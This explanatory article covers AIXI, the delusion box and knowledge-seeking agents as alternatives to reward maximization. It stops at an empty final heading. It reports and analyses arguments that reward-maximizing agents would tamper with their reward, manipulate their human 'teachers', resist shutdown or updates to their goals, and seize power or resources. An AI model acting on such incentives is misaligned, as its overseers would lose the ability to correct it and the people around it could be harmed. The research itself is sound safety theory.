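# Knowledge-seeking and survival agents as alternatives to the reward-maximizing AIXI

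## AIXI and the proposal to replace its reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, has unlimited computing power, and acts to maximize its expected reward, a number that arrives with each observation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in March 2000 and gave a gentler introduction in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau kept AIXI's design but changed its goal. One of their agents seeks knowledge of its environment instead of reward, and another seeks only its own survival.

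Replacing AIXI's reward is meant to address reward hijacking. An agent built to maximize a number has a reason to take control of whatever produces it, and a more capable agent is better placed to do so. Knowledge looked like a goal that hijacking could not satisfy, and the survival agent also seemed to have little use for it. But both goals may cause other problems. An agent that seeks knowledge or survival could resist being switched off, gather resources, or run experiments that wreck what it studies.

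Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even an endless computation that keeps revising its answer cannot settle on AIXI's exact choices, although it can settle on nearly optimal ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports a rough approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules beforehand. But AIXI is mainly useful as a theoretical limit, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best-understood theory of what machine intelligence approaches as it grows. If an agent with perfect reasoning and unlimited computation would hijack its reward, the problem is its goal, and making the agent more intelligent will not fix it.

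### Histories, programs and weights

At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and the environment returns an observation. The record of everything exchanged so far is the history, written h, and it is the only evidence the agent has about its environment. For AIXI, each observation contains both ordinary information, such as a camera image, and the reward.

Hutter models an environment as a computer program, q, that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations as output. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it prints exactly the observations in it. He assumes only that some program could produce the world. This assumption is weak enough to allow worlds whose rules change over time, worlds that contain other intelligent beings (so long as a computer could simulate them), and worlds where one wrong move does permanent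 damage.

AIXI starts with a degree of belief in each program, set by the universal prior, which gives a program q of length |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|). This is the probability of producing q by flipping a fair coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Hutter also traces the idea to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

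Program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and this difference becomes negligible for pure prediction given enough data. But it may permanently affect an agent that acts, because a bad early belief can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Leike showed that an unlucky or deliberately harmful choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

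The agent learns by changing the weights it gives to environments. If every environment is deterministic, each observation eliminates those that predicted something else, and the rest keep their relative weights. If the environments give only probabilities, the agent uses the mixture, which is its overall prediction, an average over all environments by their current weights. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what happened, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, gives this rule. For example, if an environment assigned 0.8 to an event and the mixture assigned 0.4, the environment's weight doubles.

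### The general agent

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, wrote AIXI as one member of a family. Every agent in the family chooses its action by the same three lines:

aₜ = the action a with the highest vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao is ha followed by the observation o. The first line selects the action with the highest value. The second defines an action's value as an average over every possible next observation, weighted by ρ(o | ha), the observation's probability under the mixture. This probability is the fraction of the total weight on programs still consistent with the history that falls on programs that print o.

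In the third line, the utility function u assigns a number to a history, and the horizon function w weights that number according to the step t at which the agent is deciding and the length |h| of the history it is imagining. The agent then adds the value of the best action it could take next, which it calculates by returning to the second line one step further into the future. It therefore looks ahead through a tree of its possible actions and the world's possible responses, assuming that at each later branch it will choose the best action given what it has learned by then.

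AIXI is the case where u(h) is the latest reward in the history and ρ is the universal prior. Ring and Orseau use the simplest horizon, which gives a weight of 1 to every step up to some fixed distance ahead and 0 after that. Their other agents have the same three lines with a different u and sometimes a different w. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's browser demonstration of these agents, likewise has a general "utility agent" that becomes the ordinary reward learner when its utility is set equal to the reward.

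AIXI is optimal in the narrow sense that, as Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It may still do terribly in a particular environment. Hutter gives a pair of environments in which the first action determines all future rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 0 to a reward of 0 forever, and in the other it is the reverse. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets a reward of 0 forever in one of the two environments. Hutter had also offered a second guarantee, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that every policy meets this condition in the class of all computable environments, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

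### Two levers, two steps

In a small example of the recursion, only two programs are possible, the agent can pull a left or a right lever, and the world ends after two pulls. The agent observes only the reward.

| Environment | Program length | Prior weight | Share of belief | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1 |

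If the agent pulls left first, it gets 0.4 in either environment, so it learns nothing. At the second step, left is worth 0.4 and right is worth 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, so the agent pulls left again and its total is 0.8.

Suppose the agent pulls right first. With probability 1/3 it sees a reward of 1, which rules out environment A, so it pulls right again and ends with 2. With probability 2/3 it sees 0, which rules out B, so it pulls left and ends with 0.4. The value of pulling right first is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.93.

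So the agent pulls right, even though right has the lower expected reward at the first step. It explores without any bonus for curiosity, because it can use the result in the second step. With a horizon of one step, the same agent would pull left.

The answer also depends on the prior. If program B were 5 bits long, its share of belief would drop to 1/9 and starting with right would be worth only about 0.58. The agent would pull left twice and never learn what the right lever does. AIXI can also fail by giving up exploration too early when its future is infinite.

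Discussions of knowledge-seeking agents often use two measures of uncertainty, and the lever example illustrates both. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and the agent's initial probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 have about 0.92. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the agent pulls right and sees a reward of 1, its probability for B rises from 1/3 to 1, and the divergence is the base-2 logarithm of 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it sees 0, its probability for A rises from 2/3 to 1, and the divergence is about 0.58 bits.

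The average of those two moves, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.92 bits. This equals the entropy the agent started with, because the pull removes all of its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Another option is to use the entropy of the next observation instead of the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two are equal here but differ in a world with real randomness, and the early and later knowledge-seeking agents differ in which one they use.

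### Why replace the reward

In these equations, reward is part of the observation, and they do not depend on how it got there. Suppose that the right lever in environment B does no useful work and is a short circuit that writes a 1 into the reward channel. Every number in the example stays the same, so the agent still pulls the lever.

In 2003, Hutter wrote that an intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the human "teachers" who reward it, and that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He expected AIXI to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. This reassurance is weak because it holds only if tampering reduces the agent's later reward, as a drug habit harms the user's health. An agent that can hold the signal at its maximum and still look after itself loses no reward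 by tampering.

Ring and Orseau took the opposite view. They gave their agents a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them, and argued that the reward maximizer would use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still makes this kind of argument. It calls reward tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously, and adds that such an agent would also have to prevent anyone from turning it off or stopping the tampering. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that rewards "can easily be faked", whereas knowledge cannot.

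The second motive for replacing AIXI's reward is that somebody has to supply it. Orseau (2011) objected in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its tasks, so it is not fully autonomous. In the journal version, Orseau (2014) added that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Orseau's replacement is halfway between Solomonoff's theory, which only predicts, and AIXI, which acts to gain reward. It acts to explore its whole world and needs no one to evaluate it.

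These motives conflict. The worry about hijacking is that the designer's control over the agent can fail, while Orseau's second complaint is that the agent depends on such control at all. Hutter wanted this dependence, writing that people would be the agent's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". An agent with no teacher has no reward channel to seize, but people also lose that channel as a way to ask the agent for something. Whether removing the channel is worthwhile depends on what the agent does when left to its own goal.

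The proposals all date from 2011. Ring and Orseau presented theirs in August at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California, along with a companion paper on agents that can modify themselves. According to Orseau's interview with Muehlhauser, the two introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in that work, and his solo paper of the same year developed it and proved convergence. The general family of agents took much longer to formalize. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that Orseau's general agent "hints at (but does not rigorously develop)" a wide class of utility functions, and they work out the missing mathematics. Their reason, which is close to the first motive, is that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

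Replacing the reward with another utility function does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its observations. The function u scores a history of observations, which the agent may be able to alter. Aslanides claims only that a utility agent can care about the real state of the world "in principle", and only if it does not delude itself. A replacement for reward has to be something the agent cannot obtain by altering its observations.

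## The delusion box and the agents that use it

Ring and Orseau considered how four kinds of agent would behave if each had a delusion box. They argued that the reward maximizer, an agent with a fixed goal, and an agent that tries to predict its next observation would all use the box to falsify their own observations, and that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not do so consistently.

This suspicion about reward maximizers predates the delusion box. Hutter described AIXI on a mailing list in April 2002, and the next day Wei Dai (2002) replied in *Re: decision theory papers* that the environment in this model has to judge the agent's decisions as well as respond to them. Unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, Dai wrote, the agent can exploit the judge's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything real, as drug abusers do. Dai suggested having the agent do the judging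 itself, with objectives about the state of the world and not only about the information it receives.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI* ("Friendly AI"), described two ways for AIXI to go wrong. In one, a self-improving version of AIXI replaces the button its makers press with an internal counter that it can increase at will and that still fits their formal definition of a reward channel. In the other, everything works exactly as Hutter specified, and AIXI remakes everything within its reach to keep the reward at the maximum, with no regard for human lives. Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky backed the warning with a calculation, but Ring and Orseau supplied a setting simple enough for one.

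Many researchers call this behavior wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward center of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) treats the delusion box as a precise analogue of that experiment for reward-maximizing agents, and as a natural way to extend the idea to agents that have no reward signal.

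Wireheading differs from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which learns to drive in circles. Its sensors are accurate, and its designers can fix the problem by rewarding something else. But if an agent can overwrite the reward, it doesn't matter how well the designers chose it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction and concludes that wireheading calls for designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

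### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world into two parts. The inner environment is everything the agent has to deal with, and the delusion box stands between the inner environment and the agent. Each action also has two parts:

action = (a program d for the box, an action on the inner environment)

observation received = d(observation sent by the inner environment)

For example, suppose the inner environment sends a cleaning robot an image of a dirty floor and a reward of 0.2. The box's initial setting is for d to copy its input, so the robot receives both unchanged. If d instead keeps the image but replaces the reward with 1, the robot sees the same dirty floor but gets full reward.

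AIXI's equations need no change to accommodate the box, because the box and the inner environment together form one program that is among the environments the agent already considers possible. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but it can learn this by varying the first part and watching its observations change. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to d, so nobody in it can read the program and respond.

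*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a narrower version of the delusion box, a "self-delusion function" that changes only the reward and is part of the world's state instead of the agent's action. If a robot rewires its reward sensor to report 1, the world enters a state in which the robot receives a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. This is closer than Ring and Orseau's version to physical tampering, which an agent does once and then benefits from. In their version, the agent sends the box a program at every step, and the program can rewrite the whole observation.

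### The reward maximizer

Ring and Orseau claim in their Statement 1 that the reward maximizer will use the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the best program is one that always outputs a reward of 1. Only doubt about whether the box exists could stop the agent from using it.

Let P be the agent's belief that its environment contains a box, and r the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Then, per step:

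value of using the box > P · 1

value of not using it < P · r + (1 − P) · 1

In the first line, the agent gets 1 if the box exists, and the argument counts whatever it gets otherwise as nothing. In the second, it gets r if the box exists, and the argument generously allows it a perfect 1 if not. The agent is certain to prefer the box once the first bound exceeds the second:

P > P · r + 1 − P

P · (2 − r) > 1

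P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it brings 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent already earning a high reward has less to gain from the box, so it has to be more certain that the box is there.

These figures are upper limits. Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it could well start much earlier, because both bounds are biased against using the box. If honest work brings r whether or not there is a box, and trying to use a box that isn't there still brings nothing, the agent compares P with r, and the thresholds drop to 0.5 and 0.9. If a failed attempt loses no reward, because that part of the action has no effect in a world without a box, the agent will try the box whenever its belief that the box exists is above zero.

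Ring and Orseau note that the agent would still use the box if it were built as a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Using the box raises expected utility, so the proof requirement does not prevent it.

### The goal-seeker

The second agent has a goal written into its utility function. Its utility is 1 at the step when it achieves the goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other step. Its horizon halves the value of success with each step of delay, so success after n steps is worth 2^(−n).

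This agent decides for itself whether it has succeeded, much as Dai suggested, so it has no outside judge to fool. But it decides from its observations alone, and the delusion box can produce any observations the agent chooses.

Let n be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and m the number of actions needed to achieve it honestly. The agent receives one observation per action, so m can't be smaller than n. The values are:

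value of using the box > P · 2^(−n)

value of not using it < 2^(−m)

The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 2^(n−m). Suppose the goal is to see an opponent resign at chess. One observation is enough, so n is 1. If an honest win takes 30 moves, the threshold is 2^(−29), or about 1 in 537 million, so the agent uses the box even when it thinks the box is very unlikely to exist. The threshold rises to 1/2 if an honest win takes two moves, and to 1 if it takes one. In the one-move case, the argument gives no reason to cheat, since the fake victory would come no sooner than the real one.

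Statement 2, that the goal-seeker will also use the box, holds only where there is a shortcut, and the size of the effect is due to the steep horizon. If the horizon valued early and late success equally, the box's only advantage would be certainty, which would still matter for any goal the agent might fail to reach. Dai's other suggestion, objectives about the world itself, addresses the cause of the problem and resembles the remedy Hibbard (2012) later worked out in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

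### The prediction-seeker

The third agent always predicts that its next observation will be the one its mixture makes most probable, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it is right. It has the same flat horizon as the reward maximizer. Understanding something is usually the way to predict it, so we might expect this agent to study the world closely.

An agent studying its world makes mistakes before it learns to predict correctly. Suppose each observation is a single bit. The agent predicts the bit favored by at least half the weight on the environments consistent with its observations so far, so a wrong prediction eliminates at least half of that weight. The true environment q is never eliminated, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed about −log₂ of q's prior weight. Under the universal prior, this is the length of q in bits. The agent therefore makes at most about 20 mistakes in a world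 that takes 20 bits to describe, but could make a million in one that takes a million bits.

The agent can avoid most of these mistakes if it learns only that there is a box. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced of the box than to identify the world behind it, because the environments with a box together have more prior weight than the one true environment. If environments with a box start with 1/16 of the prior weight, the same formula gives about four mistakes. Once those environments hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros. The agent then makes no more mistakes, because nothing from the inner environment reaches it.

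This argument for Statement 3 is looser than the other two. A world with a box and the same world without one produce identical observations until the agent tries the box, so mistakes about the inner environment count equally against both. The agent could make many such mistakes without becoming more convinced that a box exists, so making few mistakes is not enough without some experimenting.

The benefit of the box also depends on the inner environment. If that environment is deterministic, an agent that keeps watching will eventually stop making mistakes, so blinding itself prevents only a limited number of them. If the environment has some randomness, the watching agent will keep making mistakes forever. For example, it can't predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, whereas the blind agent is always right.

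### How far the arguments go

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard likewise wrote in 2012 that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He added that they do not depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities. If so, the problem isn't specific to AIXI, and a better prior would not remove it.

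The largest gap in the arguments is the assumption that the agent believes the box exists. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is "as high as needed". But AIXI could miss a delusion box by exploring too little, just as the lever-pulling agent may never try the right lever. The arguments support the claim that an agent convinced the box exists will use it, but they do not establish that every reward maximizer will find one.

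This result is still serious, because a designer who assumes the agent will never find the box is relying on its ignorance. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent is likely to find a short circuit like this, since any real-world agent has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

Hutter's position seems to have shifted. In 2012 he thought it unlikely that AIXI would hack its reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper and described such answers as "semi-formal". In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in its own reward, and offer a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek such power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for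 AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as though the matter were settled, but their 2011 arguments don't settle it.

### Which agents can still see

The reward maximizer can program the box to replace only its reward, which is a separate part of the observation, and pass everything else through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

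The prediction-seeker has no such option, because it has to predict the whole observation and any information it lets through could lead to a wrong prediction. The goal-seeker generally has to replace its observations too, because its goal is a pattern in them. It only has to do this until the fake string ends, which may take a single step, and after that it has no more utility to gain.

The agents considered so far are immortal, and Ring and Orseau point out that they "have nothing to lose by using the delusion box". An immortal reward maximizer with a working box gets a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does to the inner environment. It therefore has no reason to prefer seizing power to doing nothing, and is not dangerous in the way Yudkowsky feared.

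That changes if something in the inner environment can interrupt the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that might take control of much of human society and its economy to secure electricity and replacement parts for its computer. An agent that can be destroyed needs to watch for threats. The reward maximizer can do this while the box supplies its reward, but the prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for threats and predicting perfectly.

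## Why a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent, the fourth that Ring and Orseau considered, is nearly the opposite of the prediction-seeker. It learns most when an observation violates its expectations, so it gains little from a box that outputs exactly what the agent tells it to.

### Ruling out environments

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is:

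u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments still consistent with the history h. If the weights add up to 1, the agent starts with a utility of −1. As observations rule out environments, ρ(h) shrinks and the utility rises toward 0. ρ(h) is also the probability the agent would have assigned to h in advance, so the agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible.

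The agent's horizon gives a weight of 1 to the step a fixed distance ahead and 0 to every other step. The agent therefore tries to know as much as it can by that step, regardless of how much it knows before then.

Suppose a room has three switches, each either up or down, and the agent looks at one switch per step. The eight possible arrangements give eight deterministic environments, each with a prior weight of 1/8. The agent knows that all eight include a delusion box.

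| Observations so far | Environments left if the agent watches honestly | Utility | Environments left if the box always prints "up" | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1/2 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1/4 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1/8 | 8 | −1 |

Three observations made without the delusion box narrow the eight possible environments to one. Using a box programmed to print "up" rules out none of them, because the box would print "up" in all eight.

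Even a cleverer program could not reveal new differences between environments, because the box gives the same output whenever it receives the same observation. A program can hide differences, but one that only swaps "up" and "down" is harmless, because the agent knows about the swap and can undo it.

Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 4 generalizes this example. Nothing the agent sends to the box can bring ρ(h) below the total weight of the environments that contain a box, which is 1 in the room with the switches. Observing the inner environment directly can bring ρ(h) down toward the weight of the true environment alone, which is 1/8. The agent therefore does better by avoiding the box.

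In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau pointed out that an agent that wanted perfect prediction might jump into a trap, a situation it can never leave, where every action brings the same observation. But the knowledge-seeking agent gives such a move no value, because observations that never vary rule out no hypotheses about its environment.

### What Statement 4 leaves open

Statement 4 concerns an "optimal" agent that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau define it by using the true environment instead of the mixture to forecast the agent's observations, while keeping ρ in the utility function. This agent knows that the switches are, say, up, down and up, but still looks at them because its utility depends on what its history rules out, not on what it knows.

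Ring and Orseau say only that they "expect" an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly and to converge on the optimal agent's behavior. The convergence proof in Orseau's solo paper covers only deterministic environments.

The statement also rules out only "consistently" using the box. The agent may have a good reason to use it once, because the box is part of the world it wants to know about. Suppose the agent doubts that the box exists, so it considers 16 equally likely environments, one for each arrangement of the switches with and without a box. It can make four observations before the step that counts. Three unaltered observations identify the arrangement and leave two environments. For its fourth, the agent can look again at a switch it knows is up and program the box to report "down". If it sees "down", the box exists, and if it sees "up", there is no box.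 Either way, ρ(h) ends at 1/16, whereas a fourth unaltered observation would have left it at 1/8.

The agent might also use the box for a less sensible reason. In the example with eight environments, an agent with five observations before the step that counts needs only three, so it can use the other two on the box without losing anything. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the first action in alphabetical order, which might be one that uses the box. The step that counts moves forward as the agent does, so the agent has five observations left again at its next decision and could put off looking at the switches forever. This problem disappears if there is always more to learn about the world than the agent can observe before its horizon, so the argument for Statement 4 works best in a complex world.

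### Whether an agent can fake knowledge

Orseau gave Muehlhauser a more general reason why this agent does not delude itself. He said an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because "it already knows what it would introduce". This holds only if the agent knows what it wrote, remembers writing it, and can predict what it will observe as a result.

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent always knows what it wrote, because its history includes every program it sends to the box. A physical agent might tamper with its sensors without understanding how, for example by pulling on a loose cable. The result could then surprise it, but it would also learn something true about its own wiring.

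Orseau's claim does not cover an agent that can falsify its memory. In the model, the agent can change what it observes but not the record of what it has observed. If an agent could rewrite that record, and its utility depended on the stored history, it could easily fake knowledge. It could store a false history so strange that only one very long program fits it, and ρ(h) would drop almost to 0. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had also studied environments that can read and rewrite an agent's memory, and that an agent would generally find it difficult to notice such changes.

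Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Statement 4 also depends on the agent being unable to program the box to generate all observations with equal probability. A box that tossed coins would give the 2011 agent an endless supply of improbable observations, which it values whether or not it learns anything from them.

### Surprises from hard computation

A program's output can surprise an agent that cannot run the program, even if the program involves no randomness. This can happen to any real agent, but not to one with unlimited computing power.

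Suppose the agent in the room programs the box to print ten digits of π, starting at the trillionth, and has no time to calculate them. It gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so seeing all ten makes its history ten billion times less probable. By the agent's own measure, the digits are worth about 33 bits and the switches only 3. But seeing the digits doesn't rule out any of the eight possible arrangements of the switches.

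Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) formalize this effect in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot add information. They proved that it can for an observer with limited computing time, provided that secure pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output contains at most 256 bits of information by the standard measure, but an observer with limited time and no access to the seed sees nearly a million bits of randomness. An agent that chose the seed could predict the output by running the generator, so to surprise itself it would need a calculation too long for it to finish.

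An agent can be surprised without learning. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, where a simple rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbors'. With one rule, the models soon predicted the result well. With another equally short rule, they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving as they were given more computation.

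A bounded agent could program its box with the second kind of rule and be surprised forever without learning anything. With the third kind, it would gain real knowledge, much as mathematicians do when they reason from axioms. It would still learn nothing about the room, so whether this counts as cheating depends on what its designers wanted it to know.

In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022), Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber built a small system that generates its own reward in this way. One neural network designs programs that answer yes or no, and a second network predicts the answers. The first network's reward is information gain, measured by how much the second network's predictions change when it trains on the result. In one experiment the programs took no input from any environment, so all the reward came from computation. The researchers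 also argue that if physical actions require far more resources than calculation, most of an agent's early experiments may be thought experiments like these.

The reward in this experiment declined steadily after a short initial phase. Herrmann and colleagues call this a natural effect, since each new result changes a model less once it has trained on many others. The decline suggests that an agent may come to find its own puzzles less rewarding, but the programs were tiny, and the later ones tended to run slightly longer. An agent with access to much harder programs might not run out of surprises so soon. The experiment also had no outside world for the agent to return to.

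An older design does not reward surprise. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes a 1997 system in which two modules proposed programs and bet on the outcomes. The loser, surprised by the outcome, gave reward to the winner, so a module could gain reward only by correctly predicting an outcome that its opponent got wrong.

When language models set their own problems, the problems can degenerate. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write mathematical statements for another copy to prove. In one version, they rewarded the writer only for problems the solver found hard but could sometimes solve. Eventually, over 80% of the problems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and these convoluted problems did not help the solver improve on its real task. The researchers prevented this by having a third copy score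 each problem for clarity and relevance to a fixed set of unsolved problems.

The test is indirect, because the writer was rewarded for difficulty rather than knowledge. But the remedy was to have a judge assess relevance, and Orseau wanted an agent that needs nobody to evaluate it.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports a related failure in models that predict the output of programs another model writes. When the researchers removed the gate that controls which data enter training, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward they tried, so a better utility function alone would not have prevented the collapse.

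Orseau's claim is about agents that can compute everything, so these results don't refute it. But nobody can apply it to a real machine without checking which observations the machine fails to predict. An agent whose utility counts only changes in its beliefs about the switches would gain nothing from the digits of π, since all eight arrangements predict the same digits. A designer would have to specify which beliefs count, though.

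### Other goals that resist the box

Orseau also told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking "may be the only non-trivial utility function" that an agent cannot fake, though he was not completely sure. The qualifier "non-trivial" is needed because it is easy to write a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent leaves the box alone and depends on nothing else.

Other forms of curiosity do not automatically resist the box. One well-known alternative to knowledge is empowerment, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines as the most information that an agent's action can carry about the next state. Empowerment is high when the agent's actions can lead to many different results and it can predict which action leads to which. An agent that can move in four directions on a grid has an empowerment of 2 bits. But if it measures results by what it observes,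 and a delusion box lets it print any of 256 observations, its empowerment is 8 bits, the maximum for 256 observations, because the box gives it complete control over what it sees.

Ring and Orseau mention one other goal that gives an agent no reason to use the box. A surprise-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction, and the box cannot supply such surprises either. This goal is too similar to knowledge-seeking to be strong evidence against Orseau's guess.

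Hibbard's model-based utility functions are a stronger counterexample, and Hibbard published them in 2012, the year before the interview. The agent calculates its utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment, which is the single program q that best explains its history, given the prior. It then scores what is happening in the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as the positions of objects the agent can't see. P(z | h, q) is the probability of those states given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q is the score the agent gives them. In Hibbard's analogy, watching a film while the dogs are in the kitchen changes what the viewer sees but not what the viewer believes about the dogs.

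In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss decides its next value. The agent observes the variable through a sensor whose reading it can overwrite. The agent's utility is 1 when it correctly predicts the variable's next value, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent watches the sensor, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it loses track of the variable and its average drops to 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the sensor alone. If its utility depended on the reading instead of the variable, it could overwrite every reading to match its prediction and get 1 every time, just as the prediction-seeker does.

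To do this, the agent has to learn that the variable and the reading are different things, and it can learn this by using the delusion box. It overwrites the reading for a step or two, stops, and sees the old value come back, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. Hibbard gives his agent a separate training period for learning its model, and suggests that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function could guide it during that period.

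Hibbard's approach requires designers to describe in advance what the agent should care about. For example, they might set its utility to 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to find something in its learned model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". Designers can write such a description if they know the environment completely, as in chess, or partly, as in the physical world, but not if they know nothing about it. Knowledge-seeking needs no such description. Orseau's guess is therefore more plausible if it covers only goals that make sense in any environment.

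A model-based utility function also needs an accurate model. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. As the model improves, the designers will want to update the utility function that depends on it, but an agent that maximizes the current version may try to stop them.

Randomness has opposite effects on the two approaches. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model can predict everything without observing it, so a model-based utility function gives the agent no reason to keep its sensors accurate. Hibbard therefore relies on the real universe being random. The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, works properly only in a deterministic world. Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves.

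### An undeceived agent may still be useless or harmful

Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent "behaves completely as expected", and that it may be the best choice for building an artificial general intelligence. By "as expected" they mean that the agent pursues its own utility function without deceiving itself, which does not imply that it does anything its designers want.

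If the cleaning robot sought knowledge, it would see the dirty floor accurately but have no reason to clean it, and it might spill something else to see how far it spreads. A model-based utility function could give the robot a reason to clean, but only if its designers described a clean floor correctly.

An agent can also gather true information that doesn't help with its task. *InfoPO* (2026) considers how this might happen to a language model that earns reward for information while it assists customers. Because long answers change its predictions about what to do next, the model could keep asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" and never ask for the order number it needs.

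Resisting the box may make an agent more dangerous. Once its box works, an immortal reward maximizer has an unlimited supply of utility and can ignore the world. Ring and Orseau point out that the knowledge-seeking agent has no such supply, so it has to keep investigating. Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents are still prone to unintended harmful actions, such as taking resources from people.

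## Telling information from noise

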